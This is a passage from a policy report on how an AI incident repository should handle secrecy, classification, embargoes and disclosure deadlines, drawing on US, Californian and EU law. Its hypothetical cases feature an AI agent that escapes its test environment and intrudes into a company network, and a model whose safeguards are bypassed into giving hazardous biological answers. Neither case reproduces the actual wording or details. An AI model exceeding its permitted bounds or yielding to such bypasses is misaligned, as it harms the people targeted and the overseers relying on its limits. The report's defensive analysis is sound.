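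Rules for contractors were also unfinished in the autumn of 2026. Mondaq's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding And Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026) explains that a rule proposed on 23 June would require civilian agencies' contractors to meet NIST security standards for CUI and report a breach within 72 hours of discovering it. In early October, lawyers did not expect a final version before the end of the year. Defence contractors already have similar duties, but in July the Pentagon suspended its programme of outside compliance checks. A clearinghouse that hires a company to store its files should therefore put security requirements and inspections in the contract. The 72-hour deadline would apply to that company but not to the agency itself. CISA took about five months to notify chemical plants that intruders had entered its system.

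### Classification under Executive Order 13526

Classification is a formal government marking that limits information to people with a security clearance and a need to know. The rules come from Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. An authorised official may classify information if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to describe that damage. The three levels, in order of increasing expected damage, are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret.

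The information must also fall into one of eight categories. One covers weaknesses in systems and infrastructure that relate to national security, so the flaw in Case A might qualify if power companies or the armed forces run the software. Another covers the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction, which fits the answers in Case B. The order also allows an official to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something damaging that none reveals alone. This rule could apply to the Case B transcript even if every sentence in it appeared in a textbook.

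When classifying information, the official sets a date or event that will end the secrecy. In Case A, the event could be the release of the patch. If the official can't choose an earlier date or event, the limit is normally ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive information. The government automatically declassifies historically valuable records after 25 years unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers information that would help someone make or use weapons of mass destruction, so the answers in Case B could stay secret for much longer.

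The order still seems to be in force in December 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the system, cited it as the basis for its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) and still names it in *ISOO Reports*, a list of its publications. The Public Interest Declassification Board, an official advisory body, also treats the 25-year deadline as current in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). The board was preparing for the deadline on records about the attacks of 11 September 2001.

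Secrecy can also end early for political reasons. In July 2026, President Trump gave his acting intelligence director wide freedom to declassify, according to *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A former official warned that he could release a lot if he didn't care about exposing cyber exploits or getting people killed. A developer that hands over a dangerous record relies on the judgement of future officials as well as present ones.

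### Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act

Information in the strictest category, Restricted Data, is secret without an official having to classify it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only data that the government has removed from the category. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the restriction begins when someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government.

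In the 1960s the U.S. government asked two young physicists without access to nuclear secrets to try to design a bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission gave them "Q" clearances because any design they produced would itself be secret. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a student at Princeton, designed a bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified the result.

Energy Department procedures have allowed one partial exception. Researchers could work openly on some new methods of separating isotopes, a step in making bomb material, until a method showed a reasonable potential to produce useful quantities. Researchers might have trouble recognising when their work had reached that point and become restricted.

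A chat model that produced a workable nuclear weapon design would probably create Restricted Data too. No court has ruled on this or settled whether the born-secret rule is compatible with the First Amendment. The rule covers only nuclear information, so it can't apply to the biological answers in Case B. A similar rule for biology would solve the immediate problem of a dangerous transcript, but it could leave researchers unsure what they were allowed to publish, as early nuclear scientists often were. Biology also has far more civilian researchers whose ordinary work might fall under a vague definition.

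### Classifying the output of a private company's model

Executive Order 13526 applies only to information that the US government owns, produces, has someone produce for it, or controls. A transcript on a developer's servers normally meets none of these conditions. If the user in Case B had asked about a nuclear weapon, the Atomic Energy Act could restrict the answers wherever they were stored, but officials have no similar power over biological information.

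Officials can classify what they write about the transcript. The two biologists' assessment is the government's own work, and its reasoning may be as hazardous as the answers in the transcript. It is less clear whether officials can classify the clearinghouse's copy of the transcript. They could argue that the order covers that copy because the agency controls access to it. But classifying the copy would not give the agency control of the original, which the developer could still show to an outside expert, subject to its contracts and to privacy and export law.

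The government can, however, classify results from the start when a company produces them on its behalf, as Developer B would if the NSA hired it to test its model on biological questions. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of 2 June 2026, calls for a related arrangement, a classified process to measure AI models' cyber capabilities, and lets agencies share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". A developer might therefore learn that its model had crossed a threshold but not which test showed it.

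The same order created a voluntary clearinghouse for software flaws, run with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It also lets developers give the government early access to powerful models under confidentiality terms. But it doesn't create a FOIA exemption for what they submit, and only Congress could. A president can set the rules for classification, though, and Exemption 1 depends on those rules.

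The main practical difficulty is staff without security clearances. An engineer at Developer B who had already read the whole transcript might be unable to read the government's classified analysis of it. Obtaining a clearance can take months and requires a government sponsor for the company, and foreign citizens, who include many AI researchers in the United States, are normally ineligible. Restricted Data would be worse, because the engineer's laptop might already contain nuclear information that is unlawful to store there.

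Agencies can reduce this problem by writing a second, unclassified version of an analysis that contains only what its readers need. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, did something similar when they built a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations. The agency gave Anthropic's technical staff a list of warning signs they could use, but not the secrets behind it. In Case B, officials could describe which kinds of request the new safeguards should catch and leave out how the biologists judged the answers.

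### Stopping other people from publishing

A legal ground for refusing a request doesn't give an agency power over people who learn the same information elsewhere. In March 1979 the US government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop The Progressive, a political magazine, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, had no security clearance and had worked from unclassified sources, but the government argued that the article still contained Restricted Data.

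Judge Robert Warren granted the injunction because he thought wrongly ruling for the magazine might help cause a nuclear war. The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeal court ruled, a newspaper in Madison published a letter from another amateur researcher with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and The Progressive published the article that autumn. United States v. Progressive therefore ended without a final ruling on whether the government could have won. By suing, the government had also confirmed that Morland was at least partly right.

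The government has a stronger legal case for keeping nuclear secrets unpublished than a repository would usually have for its incident details, because the Atomic Energy Act explicitly allows courts to stop people from disclosing Restricted Data. No comparable statute covers software flaws or biology. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government had classified them. A judge might still stop someone from publishing instructions for a biological weapon if there were strong evidence of immediate danger. But a repository can't count on getting such an order within days, and copies may spread online in the meantime.

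In Case A, the company whose systems the agent entered owns its logs and has its own reasons to publish them. Hugging Face, for example, published an account before OpenAI's technical report came out. A clearinghouse can ask a victim to wait, or make silence a condition of receiving restricted information, but it usually can't stop someone from publishing facts they already had.

Voluntary restraint worked for about a decade in cryptography. In the late 1970s the NSA worried that academic papers on the subject would help foreign governments. Its director, Bobby Ray Inman, considered asking for a new law but settled on a system in which researchers could send their papers to the agency for review before publication. The system broke down as cryptography grew and gained more civilian uses. AI research is already much larger and more commercial than cryptography was then, so a similar scheme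 for AI incidents would probably have to be limited to a few kinds of detail.

### Confidentiality in California

FOIA does not apply to state agencies, which are covered by state public records laws. In California, SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services from the California Public Records Act, whether they come from a developer or a member of the public. The exemption, in Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code (reproduced by CounselStack), also covers developers' risk assessments of the models they use internally and reports from certain employees.

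The exemption covers the whole report, even if most of it is harmless. An official doesn't need to show that releasing a particular sentence would cause harm, and so could withhold even the date. This makes reporting safer for a developer, but it hides harmless details along with hazardous ones. The exemption also lets the office refuse a request, but doesn't clearly forbid the office to publish. The section explicitly limits access to staff with a specific need to know, but only for reports about internal use.

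The office or the state's Attorney General may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The sender must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The section doesn't require recipients to promise secrecy. Once a federal agency receives a report, FOIA generally applies to it, and a state law can't justify withholding it under Exemption 3. California should therefore establish a federal legal basis for withholding the method or evidence before sending either to a federal agency.

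Another clause lets the office designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with incident reporting standards at least as strict as California's. A developer could then comply by following the federal standards, even if they didn't require a report to the state. Its reports might go only to a federal agency, where California's exemption wouldn't protect them, and might never appear in the state's statistics.

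The public's main official source of information will be the office's anonymised yearly summary. The State of California lists the first as due on 1 January 2027. The summary can't include anything that would compromise public safety or national security. This excludes the recipe in Case B, but it shouldn't exclude the number of biological incidents unless the number itself reveals sensitive information.

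### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

The European Union treats secrecy mainly as a duty of those who receive information. Article 78 of its AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires the European Commission, national authorities and others involved in enforcing the act to keep what they obtain confidential. The protected interests include trade secrets, public and national security, investigations and classified information. This protection extends beyond the reporting company's interests and could cover the biology in Case B.

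Article 78 also requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data, protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and delete it when it is no longer needed. California's incident reporting section has no equivalent deletion rule. Deletion reduces the damage from a break-in, but a repository has to reconcile it with keeping evidence for later review. The word "needed" gives officials some room to keep a file if they can explain why they still need it.

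The confidentiality duty doesn't stop authorities from sharing information or issuing warnings. They can also exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU under agreements that guarantee adequate protection. In Case A, a European authority could use such an agreement to pass the flaw to a US agency while warning operators at home. The article sets no end date for confidentiality and no test for when security outweighs the public's interest in an incident. A separate EU regulation governs public requests for documents and requires institutions to refuse if release would undermine public security.

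### The US defence bill for 2027

The House version of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual US defence policy bill, would create an AI incident programme inside the Pentagon. The law firm Wiley describes the draft in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). The programme would cover events in which an AI system causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, leaves its approved limits, or performs much worse than it should. It would also cover exploitable weaknesses, even if nobody had yet exploited them.

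Members of the armed forces, civilian employees and contractors could make protected disclosures. The Pentagon would have to write procedures for safeguarding sensitive, proprietary and classified information. A person who reported in good faith would not face adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone". Wiley considers this protection weaker than contractors may hope, because the Pentagon could still act on other evidence about the same failure.

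Even if the programme becomes law, it would cover only AI in the Pentagon's own work, so neither hypothetical case would qualify unless the developer was building or testing the system for the department. Procedures for handling a sensitive disclosure don't automatically create a FOIA exemption. Unless the final text includes one, the Pentagon would have to rely on existing exemptions or classification.

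The House passed its version with the programme included on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, which gives the vote as 219 to 206. Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA* gives it as 216 to 212. A Senate attempt to begin debate had failed on 14 July. By mid-November the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a compromise, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle it together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If Congress doesn't finish before the new members take office in January, supporters will have to reintroduce the programme.

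### Classification or a statutory exemption

There is a good case for classifying details that could contribute to mass killing. Someone who deliberately leaks national defence information can go to prison for up to ten years. Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so the intruders who entered CISA's chemical security system through a remote-access device probably couldn't have entered one that way. The government also has existing arrangements for sharing secrets with allied intelligence services. If an intelligence agency knew that a terrorist group was looking for the same biological information as the user in Case B, it could tell cleared specialists.

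Some of these advantages don't depend on classification. Congress could include the same prison sentence in a statute on AI incidents. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act already makes it a crime for federal employees to knowingly disclose protected information, punishable by up to one year in prison. An agency can also keep unclassified files on a computer with no internet connection. The links to intelligence services are harder to reproduce without classification, because those services rarely share secrets with readers without clearance.

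Critics object that classification often keeps information from the people who could fix the problem. The Public Interest Declassification Board has pointed out that excessive classification slows intelligence sharing even inside the national security system. An AI clearinghouse would have more trouble sharing classified records because many of its most useful readers work outside that system. Its officials might also classify a whole record when only one passage needs it. The 2009 order forbids classification to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment, but readers without access can't tell whether officials followed that rule.

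Classification would probably be a mistake in Case A, based on a rough calculation. Suppose it cuts each reader's chance of leaking from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000. With ten readers, the chance of a leak falls from about 1% to 0.2%. Using the earlier figure of $40 million for the harm that publication adds before the patch, this reduces the expected loss by about $320,000. But suppose finding a cleared engineer delays the patch by two weeks, and each week adds one percentage point to the chance that an attacker independently finds and uses the flaw. With a loss of $200 million, the delay adds $4 million to the expected loss, more than 12 times what the added secrecy saves.

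These figures are invented, but they would have to be very wrong to reverse the result. A statutory exemption would let the clearinghouse report the flaw to the software maker immediately and refuse public requests until the patch was out. Classification could make sense for one part of the record, such as intelligence that a foreign government was already using the flaw.

In Case B, the same reduction in leaks would save about $800,000, based on the earlier estimate of $100 million in added harm. Outside engineers don't need the biological answers to write a patch, and government specialists may already have clearances. The agency could reasonably classify the biologists' detailed assessment. It could also classify its copy of the answers if its lawyers agreed that the order covered that copy. It should leave the wording that got past the safeguards unclassified so that other developers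 can test their models against it. A statutory exemption could protect that wording without requiring every engineer to get a clearance.

To work, the exemption would have to cite FOIA's Exemption 3, as Congress has required of new secrecy statutes since 2009. It should protect hazardous details rather than whole reports, and still protect them when another federal agency receives a copy. It could also require officials to set a date for ending or reviewing the protection of each detail. Congress had not passed such a law by December 2026. Until it does, an agency holding the transcript in Case B has a strong reason to classify it, even where a less strict rule would protect the public just as well.

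## Delaying publication until a fix exists

A law can require officials to set an end date for secrecy, but it can't determine which date they should choose. For software flaws, security researchers long ago settled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they tell the maker privately, then publish when a patch is out or a deadline passes.

### From private report to publication

The process starts when someone finds a flaw and reports it to the maker. If the maker has no contact address or stops replying, a coordinator can step in. Austria's new security law gives this job to the national computer security incident response team, which also accepts anonymous reports, according to Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners' *From PHP2Shell To NISG 2026* (2026). The maker reproduces the flaw, works out which versions contain it, and writes and tests a patch. Meanwhile, the maker and the finder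 agree on a publication date. Until then, an embargo bars anyone who has the information from publishing it.

Shortly before the publication date, the maker may give the patch to companies that distribute its software, so that their customers can update at the same time as everyone else. On that date, the maker releases the patch with a short description of the flaw. The finder publishes a fuller account then or some weeks later.

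Delaying publication often depends on informal agreement. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) warns volunteers that GitHub's private reporting form has no field for an embargo or a disclosure date, so they must settle the timing with the reporter. A repository's form should have both. Governments are also writing policies on delaying publication. InfoCom's *ENISA* (2026) reports that the number of EU countries with a national policy has risen from 7 to 17 since 2024.

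### Why finders set a fixed deadline

Without a deadline, the maker has little reason to hurry, because it pays for the patch while its customers bear most of the risk of waiting. A fix can be delayed for a long time, as happened with PHP, the programming language that runs about 70% of websites whose server language is known. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that an outside audit in 2024 found signs of a flaw that later caused worldwide alarm. PHP's developers knew of no way to take over a server with it, and they feared that a fix would break other people's software. Work stalled and restarted for months. The flaw drew serious attention only in August 2026, after an outside review involving AI companies.

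Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and this has become the best-known limit. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45 days. Makers took an average of 52 days in 2021 to fix the flaws that Project Zero reported, down from about 80 in 2018, so 90 days is enough for most of them. Project Zero allows a short extension if a patch is nearly ready, and cuts the limit to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. When a maker patches in time, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing technical details.

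The threat to publish at a deadline works only if the finder sometimes carries it out, which harms customers. The earlier figures for Case A give a rough idea of when a deadline is worthwhile. Each week without a patch added $2 million to the expected loss, and describing the flaw before the patch added $40 million. Suppose a deadline brings patches forward by five weeks on average, but one maker in ten misses it. Earlier patches then reduce the expected loss per flaw by $10 million, and publishing before a patch exists adds $4 million. The deadline stops being worthwhile if more than a quarter of makers miss it.

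Some repairs take much longer than 90 days. Researchers told chip makers about the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in June 2017 and agreed to wait until January 2018 to publish, because the repair involved processors, operating systems and browsers. If AI lets attackers find the same flaw within days, secrecy protects less and a shorter deadline makes sense, but the maker still needs time to write a patch that works. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that AI has made the 90-day window pointless.

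### Case A on a calendar

The dates below are invented. The deadline is 90 days from the private report.

| Date | What happens | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2026 | The agent enters the company's network | Nothing |
| 4 November | Developer A reports to the repository, which tells the software maker and sets a deadline of 2 February | Nothing |
| 11 November | The maker reproduces the flaw and expects to need ten weeks | Nothing |
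| 18 November | The repository publishes its first entry | The first three rungs of the ladder |
| 14 January 2027 | Distributors receive the patch under embargo | No change |
| 19 January | The maker releases the patch | The name of the software and a description of the flaw |
| 18 February | 30 days have passed since the patch | The agent's general route |
| 31 March | The repository reviews what is left | The commands and logs, if most customers have updated |

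If there is no patch by 2 February, the repository should name the software and tell customers how to protect themselves, for instance by disconnecting it from the internet, but still withhold the commands. Publishing the commands would put customers at greater risk because of the maker's delay, and naming the software already puts pressure on the maker.

If attackers start using the flaw in December, the repository should publish that warning earlier than planned, since at least some attackers already know about the flaw and customers don't.

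### How the PHP embargo failed

In October 2026 the PHP project prepared to release patches for the flaw from the 2024 audit and a related one, together nicknamed PHP2Shell. Both could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. Linux distributors had the patches in advance, according to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026).

The PHP project planned to release fixes for serious flaws at 14:00 UTC on 22 October, according to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), which follows the PHP Foundation's account. At about 15:00 on 20 October, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to spread online, without technical details, and the project brought the release forward by a day. That evening Calif, the security firm that had reported the flaws, accidentally posted a video of a working attack, and copies circulated after it took the video down. The next morning Chainguard, a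 company with early access, published software containing the fix more than six hours before the agreed time. Attackers could then compare the old and new versions while most users had no patch.

A self-employed consultant who had posted the numbers later apologised. According to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, he said his contact had told him there was no embargo, and that she had been told the same by her own contact. Chainguard's chief executive defended his decision, saying he had first consulted several researchers and had released the fix to everyone, not only to customers.

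The leak formula used earlier for restricted files requires the repository to know how many readers it has. If each of ten readers tells two other people, there are 30 readers, but the repository knows of only ten. A Traffic Light Protocol label helps only if people keep it on the message when they forward it. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* acknowledges that the protocol works because participants want it to. Under Austrian law, someone who breaks an embargo may owe damages if the disclosure was unlawful, culpable and harmful, but a person who had been told that no embargo existed would be hard to call culpable.

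The plan worked well in one respect, because the PHP team had reserved the right to release early if details became public or attacks began. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* reports this condition and gives 21 October as the original release date. A repository should write down similar triggers when an embargo begins, because a leak leaves little time to negotiate them.

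### How EU law limits a delay

EU law has unusually precise rules on when an authority may hold back a report of a software flaw. They are in the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, and a regulation that supplements it, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026).

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are using and severe incidents. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. For a flaw, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix. According to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), each report goes to one national response team and normally, at the same time, to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team forwards it to the teams of other countries where the product is on sale.

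The delegated regulation governs when the first team may delay forwarding the report to the others. Separate rules govern publication. Once a fix exists, the flaw is added to a European database with the manufacturer's agreement, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations* explains that manufacturers must warn affected users without undue delay, but that in the Commission's view they may omit technical details that would make further attacks easier.

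To delay a report because of its contents, the team must conclude that the cybersecurity risks of forwarding it outweigh the security benefits. It must also conclude that it can't reduce those risks enough by restricting how the other teams handle the report, for example with Traffic Light labels or the Permissible Actions Protocol, a similar set of labels for what recipients may do with information. At least one of the four conditions in Article 3 must also apply.

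| Condition | What ends the delay |
|---|---|
| (a) The manufacturer expects to provide a patch or other effective protection within 72 hours | The 72 hours pass without effective protection |
| (b) The report contains enough to create an attack, particularly if people with few skills and resources could find and use the flaw | Effective protection becomes available |
| (c) The team can give the others enough information to protect their countries without sending the full report | Effective protection becomes available, and the team must then send the rest |
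| (d) The team learned of the flaw as the trusted intermediary in a coordinated disclosure | The delay is no longer strictly necessary and the parties consent |

The team never has to delay, and it must keep any delay as short as possible. If it does delay, it must immediately tell ENISA why and when it intends to forward the report, under the parent law's Article 16 (reproduced in Springlex's *Article 16 Establishment of a single reporting platform* (2024)). In a few extreme cases, such as when sharing the report further would create an imminent high risk, ENISA at first receives only a summary. ENISA can still recommend release if it sees a danger to the whole EU market.

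Under separate articles, the team may hold a report back from a single country if that country's team has had a security breach or can't protect the information. It may also stop using the platform if intruders compromise it.

A repository could copy most of this. The balancing test resembles the publication inequality, but the regulation adds a duty to try restricted sharing before delay. It also links most delays to an event that ends them, and a second body knows that each secret exists. Condition (b) is the weak point because it has no outer time limit. If the manufacturer never produces a fix, only the general requirement of strict necessity would end the delay. The Commission expected that few reports would let an unskilled person build an attack. AI agents can now often build one from a short description, so condition (b) may come to cover a large share of reports.

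Case A might not enter this system. The duty to report a flaw applies when a malicious actor exploits it, and an AI agent that left its test environment may not count as one. The software maker could report voluntarily under the act, but Help Net Security notes that the platform will accept voluntary reports only in a later phase. If criminals began using the flaw, the duty would apply. Condition (a) would not help a maker that needed ten weeks, but condition (c) would fit well, since other countries' teams would need only the software's name and some precautions to warn operators.

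### Objections to the regulation and its use so far

The European Commission consulted the public on a draft between 16 October and 13 November 2025. It received 34 replies from 31 respondents, and companies and business associations sent more than half of the replies, according to the explanatory memorandum in its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/* (2025).

Several respondents objected to the 72-hour limit. HackerOne (2025), a company that runs programmes for reporting flaws, cited research in which the median time to resolve a flaw was as long as 52 days. It asked for the limit to be extended when a manufacturer was still working on a repair, but the Commission kept it. The objection is weaker than it looks because the limit applies only to condition (a). A team that needs longer for a repair can use (b) or (c) if either applies.

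HackerOne's other concerns are harder to answer. It warned that collecting unpatched flaws in one place would make ENISA and the national teams more attractive targets, and it wanted a ban on using reported flaws for spying or attacks, which the final regulation does not include. Two industry groups, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Hacking Policy Council, also worried about government misuse, according to a summary of their comments by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. The Coalition also pointed out that the draft had no clear process for settling disputes about a delay and would require one country to judge another's competence, which could cause diplomatic trouble.

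ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) describes delay as exceptional. WAM's *EU urges action to counter cyberattacks targeting refrigeration systems* (2026) reports that the EU's agencies reminded manufacturers of their duty to report when attackers hit refrigeration systems in several EU countries at the start of November. But it is hard to say how the rules work in practice, because three months after the platform opened there seem to be no public figures on how many reports the national teams have delayed, or for how long. ENISA could include these figures in the report on trends it has to write every two years.

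### How quickly a secret flaw is found again

A delay protects people only while attackers don't find the flaw themselves. If others rediscover a fraction r of the remaining secrets each month, the share still secret after t months is

(1 − r)ᵗ

With r at 10%, 90% of flaws are still secret after one month, 73% after three and 53% after six. Half are no longer secret after about six and a half months. In the earlier example of a repository with 200 unpatched flaws, other people would know of 94 after six months, and the repository usually couldn't tell which ones.

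Two studies from 2017 reached very different estimates of how often someone else finds the same software flaw within a year. Ablon and Bogart, at the RAND Corporation, studied about 200 attack tools built on flaws unknown to the software's makers. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris counted duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and other widely used open-source software, and found that 15% to 20% had a second finder within a year. For Android alone, 20% had a second finder within 90 days.

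| Rate | Equivalent per month | Still secret after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND stockpile, 5.7% a year | 0.5% | 99% | 97% | 94% |
| Duplicate reports, 20% a year | 1.8% | 95% | 89% | 80% |
| Android, 20% in 90 days | 7.2% | 80% | 64% | 41% |
| Illustration | 10% | 73% | 53% | 28% |

The later Android figures in the table are probably too pessimistic. The measured share had reached only about 21% by 120 days, which suggests that finders quickly rediscover the easy flaws and leave the hard ones. The studies also measured different things. The RAND stockpile held flaws that skilled people had chosen because they were likely to last, while duplicate reports come from places where many people are searching at once. The flaws in a repository's files are probably more like those in duplicate reports, especially if an AI agent found them without much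 help.

Both studies predate capable AI agents, so today's rates are probably higher, although nobody seems to have measured them well. The PHP2Shell flaws had existed for decades. Researchers at Wiz, who helped find them, told Help Net Security that building the attack was close to the limit of what people could do unaided, and that AI models had made it easier. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, three days before the numbers leaked. Amazon doesn't know whether that attacker had inside information or found the flaws independently.

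### How long an AI capability stays scarce

If only a few companies have a model that can find a certain kind of flaw, rediscovery should be slow until others have a similar model. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks.

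Suppose, using invented rates, that others rediscover 2% of secret flaws a month while the capability is scarce and 10% a month once open models have it. If open models catch up after four months, 75% of the flaws are still secret at six months and 40% at a year. If they take seven months, the figures are 89% and 51%. A 90-day deadline would end before the catch-up in both cases, which supports keeping deadlines short and using the time to patch.

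The estimate is an average over test tasks, and open models may lag further on the hardest ones. In the tests described earlier, the open model Kimi K3 triggered many flaws but never took control of a program. The useful period can also be shorter than four months, because some attackers will get past a leading model's safeguards or steal access to it. If the repository receives a report several months after the model's release, much of the lead may already be gone.

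### Whether disclosure increases attacks

Most of the careful research on disclosure is old. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) used records from 11 million computers to study 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. These attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days, so secrecy hadn't protected the first victims. After disclosure, many more attackers used the flaws, and the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

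Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) recorded attacks on decoy computers. When a software maker patched a flaw that wasn't yet public, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks. Releasing a patch therefore discloses the flaw, even if the maker publishes no description.

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared flaws that finders published immediately and in full with flaws disclosed through more limited channels. Full disclosure brought attacks sooner and spread them to more targets, but it didn't change their total volume. The researchers couldn't assign flaws to the two groups at random, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of flaws people choose to publish at once. The main effect of early publication is still likely to be earlier attacks, which matter most while customers have no patch.

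Disclosure also speeds up repairs. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that, at any given moment, a software maker that hadn't yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one if the flaw was public. This supports the use of deadlines, although the study measured when makers released patches, not when customers installed them.

The delay between a patch's release and its installation has become the larger problem. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that the average time between a patch's release and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. In an ENISA survey reported by Help Net Security, 45% of companies that manage other organisations' IT took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems. When PHP2Shell became public, 73% of PHP installations were running versions the project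 no longer supported, according to Tom's Hardware.

Attackers used that gap immediately. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the PHP release, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and hundreds of thousands within two hours. Attempts are a poor measure of harm, though. About three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* found only a handful of confirmed break-ins, partly because the attack was hard to carry out on real systems. Some break-ins were serious, including attacks on Check Point's security products that began nine days after the patch. Intruders installed backdoors and destructive tools in those attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

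For Case A, slow updating is a reason to hold back the commands until the March review, and longer if many customers still haven't installed the patch by then.

### What to use instead of a deadline in Case B

A deadline can also work for the wording that got past Developer B's safeguards. Developer B and its competitors can test and correct their safeguards within weeks, so a 90-day limit would be generous.

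Nobody can patch the biological answers, so if the repository applied a 90-day deadline, it would publish them on day 90 with the hazard unchanged. Keeping them secret may still become less effective over time, since another model could give another user the same help. The UK estimate covers only cyber tasks, so it can't show how soon that might happen. The repository could use three other rules to decide when to release the answers.

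| Rule | If nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | The answers stay secret | Reviewers may extend the secrecy out of habit |
| Release once countermeasures exist | The answers stay secret | The countermeasures may never come |
| Automatic expiry unless renewed | The answers become public | An oversight can release something dangerous |

The second rule is the closest to a patch date. The Paraphrase Project followed a similar rule when it waited for DNA companies to update their screening software before publishing. But the countermeasure has to be strong. With the earlier invented figures, publishing the answers adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a $100 billion loss and brings $10 million in benefits. A new vaccine would have to cut the loss to $10 billion before publication broke even. Or other sources would have to improve enough to raise the chance of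 misuse without publication from 0.2% to 0.29%. No official could measure such a change, so the rule should name an observable event, such as the approval of a vaccine, and require a new expert judgement when it happens.

Automatic expiry is the best protection against officials who keep secrets out of inertia, but it is dangerous for biological information. Suppose a repository has 50 files like Case B, the secrecy of each must be renewed every year, and staff miss 1% of renewals. After ten years, they would have released about five files by accident. If each release adds $100 million of expected harm, the total is roughly $500 million. The same mistake does no net harm with patched software flaws, because the benefits of publishing after the patch outweigh the harm.

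Software details should therefore become public unless an official renews the restriction, while biological details should stay secret unless a reviewer releases them. The repository still has to make sure that reviewers actually reconsider the biological restrictions. US law on secret patents shows how renewal can become routine. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 limits each peacetime secrecy order to one year, but agencies can renew it as often as they like. About 5,000 orders were in force in the mid-2000s and about 6,000 in the early 2020s, according to government figures collected by the Federation of American Scientists. To make routine extension harder, the repository could assign each review to someone who took no part in the previous decision, and require that person to record what has changed since then in the published literature and available defences.

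## Holding a secret repository to account

Even with good rules for review and release, the public has to trust the agency about what it withholds. Suppose the public entry for Case A withholds both sets of logs as hazardous until the patch is out. The logs do contain the agent's commands, but the public entry would look the same if they also contained an alert that Developer A's staff ignored for a week, or if the rest of the file showed that the repository took a month to warn the software maker.

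The accountability problem is that the public can't tell a justified omission from one that hides a company's negligence or an agency's inaction. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, makes this precise:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(entry if unjustified) / P(entry if justified)

If a dishonest agency would publish exactly the same entry as an honest one, reading the entry doesn't change the odds that the omission is unjustified. Someone who suspected beforehand that one omission in ten was unjustified will still suspect one in ten after reading a hundred such entries. A safeguard helps only if an agency with something to hide would find it harder to satisfy than an honest agency would.

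A company's negligence is easier to deal with, because the agency usually has no reason to hide it. But when the agency was slow to act, it holds the evidence of its own failure, so someone outside the agency must be able to examine that evidence.

### The case for secrecy

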